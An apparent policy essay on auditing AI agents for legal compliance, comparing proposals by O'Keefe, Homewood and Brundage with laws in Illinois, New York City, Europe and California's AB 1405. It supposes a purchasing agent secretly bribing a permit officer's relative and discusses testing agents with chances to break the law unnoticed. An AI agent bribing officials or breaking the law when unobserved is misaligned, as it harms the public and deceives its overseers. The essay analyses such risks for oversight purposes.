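O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy them, especially in government. Others have proposed making developers or users liable when an agent does something illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues don't object to this, but point out that liability is a weak deterrent where legal immunity protects officials and the state.

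A developer could easily show that it wrote "follow the law" into its specification and trained the model on examples of lawful conduct. If that were enough proof, the law would encourage paper programs. O'Keefe and colleagues want more, since they say agents should have "a strong motivation to obey the law". Testing for that motivation means giving the agent opportunities to break the law profitably and unnoticed. A strict reading of "rigorously" could require tens of thousands of these opportunities.

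All of this would be evidence of design, which may be the right kind of evidence for a requirement about design. It lets a regulator stop a bad agent before it does any harm. To find out how a government agency's agents behaved in use, a legislature would also have to require deployment records and give someone outside the agency the right to read them.

### Cost, secrecy and missing standards

Audits are expensive, and Homewood and colleagues note that some of the cost is the same however narrow the review. These fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Illinois deals with this by covering only large developers, much as Congress exempted smaller companies from audits of their financial controls. Exempting small developers makes sense for catastrophic risks if only large companies can create them, but it makes less sense for ordinary lawbreaking, since a small company's agent can pay a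 bribe as easily as a large one's.

Outside reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest reading rooms, records of which files each reviewer opens, and background checks, but these precautions can hinder the audit. A reviewer who may not copy anything can't take away 40,000 log entries to match against the bank's list. He could instead run his own matching software on the company's premises, if the company lets him.

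A more fundamental objection is that there is no agreed standard for a good AI audit. According to a summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited accounts. The comparison only partly helps, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against. But the objection applies mainly to broad claims such as "this model is safe". An auditor can check whether a lawyer approved 600 payments before the bank sent them without needing a new standard.

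Standards might also make audits worse if auditors only check the listed items and stop looking for other problems. Brundage and colleagues, who share this worry, propose independent research on audit quality and a body modeled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors. The PCAOB still finds serious deficiencies in financial audits, which suggests that such a body would not solve the problem by itself.

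### Whether any scheme tests an agent's lawfulness

None of the laws described here requires an auditor to test whether a deployed agent obeys the law in general. An audit of the developer's procedures can easily have the opposite result from an audit of whether the agent obeys the law. The developer of the purchasing agent may have run every promised test, documented every decision and reported every incident on time while the agent was paying a permit officer's brother $9,000 a month. A careless developer's agent could also get through a quarter without breaking any law.

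The Illinois General Assembly's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. O'Keefe and colleagues take the same approach to whether a machine can commit a crime. But the risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the definition doesn't list bribery or sanctions violations. Even for the listed crimes, the auditor checks how the developer manages the risk, not whether an agent committed the crime.

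New York City's audit examines what a tool did, but it covers only one legal question and produces a ratio without determining whether the results were lawful. In Europe, a regulator could use a high-risk system's logs to investigate an unlawful act, but no auditor is required to check for such acts.

A customer can ask for more testing than the law requires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy. A government agency that hired the purchasing agent's developer could require by contract that an outside auditor compare each quarter's payments with the bank's records and read a random sample of the files. The bank that handles the company's payments could ask for the same. If AB 1405 covered the audit, the auditor would also have to report which records he had not been able to see.
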